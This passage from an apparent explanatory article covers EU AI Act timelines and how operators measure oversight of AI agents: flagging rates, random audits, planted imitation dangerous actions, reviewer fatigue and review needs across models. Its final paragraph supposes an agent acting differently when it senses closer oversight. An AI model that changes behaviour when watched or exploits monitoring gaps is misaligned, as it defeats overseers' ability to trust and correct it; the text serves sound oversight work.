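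An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in certain areas, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The areas include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under the 2027 date, while one that only helps programmers write ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk.

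### What an operator should measure

An operator can estimate most terms of the objective from its own records. For example, it can run a past month's actions through the flagging software at several settings and count the flags at each setting. Trębacz and colleagues list other figures that OpenAI tracks for its automated reviewer, including how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how many requests the reviewer approves, how much delay the reviewer adds and how often users override it.

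The rate of harm is harder to measure, because the software may miss some harmful actions. The operator also needs to review a random sample of unflagged actions, which is slow when harm is rare. If staff check 1,000 random actions and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 30 harmful actions a day for the agent in the example. The operator can measure detection more quickly by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and counting how many the software flags and how many the staff then stop.

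The planted cases should appear on both quiet and busy days, because the operator needs to know how quickly reviewers get worse at catching problems as their workload grows. Telling an 80% detection rate from a 60% one takes about 80 planted cases at each workload. At two cases a day, that is 40 working days per workload. Staff should also record how long each review takes and how long the agent waits for it.

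An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. An operator that changes the model should therefore measure again how much review the agent needs, even if the new model scores about the same on tests.

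Finally, the operator should find out whether the agent behaves differently under closer oversight, since signs of a test may make a model behave better or worse than usual. The operator could run two copies of the agent on similar work, randomly assign them different levels of oversight, and use the full records to count the harmful actions each copy attempts. If each copy normally attempts ten a day and closer oversight cuts that to eight, the operator would need about five weeks of data to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
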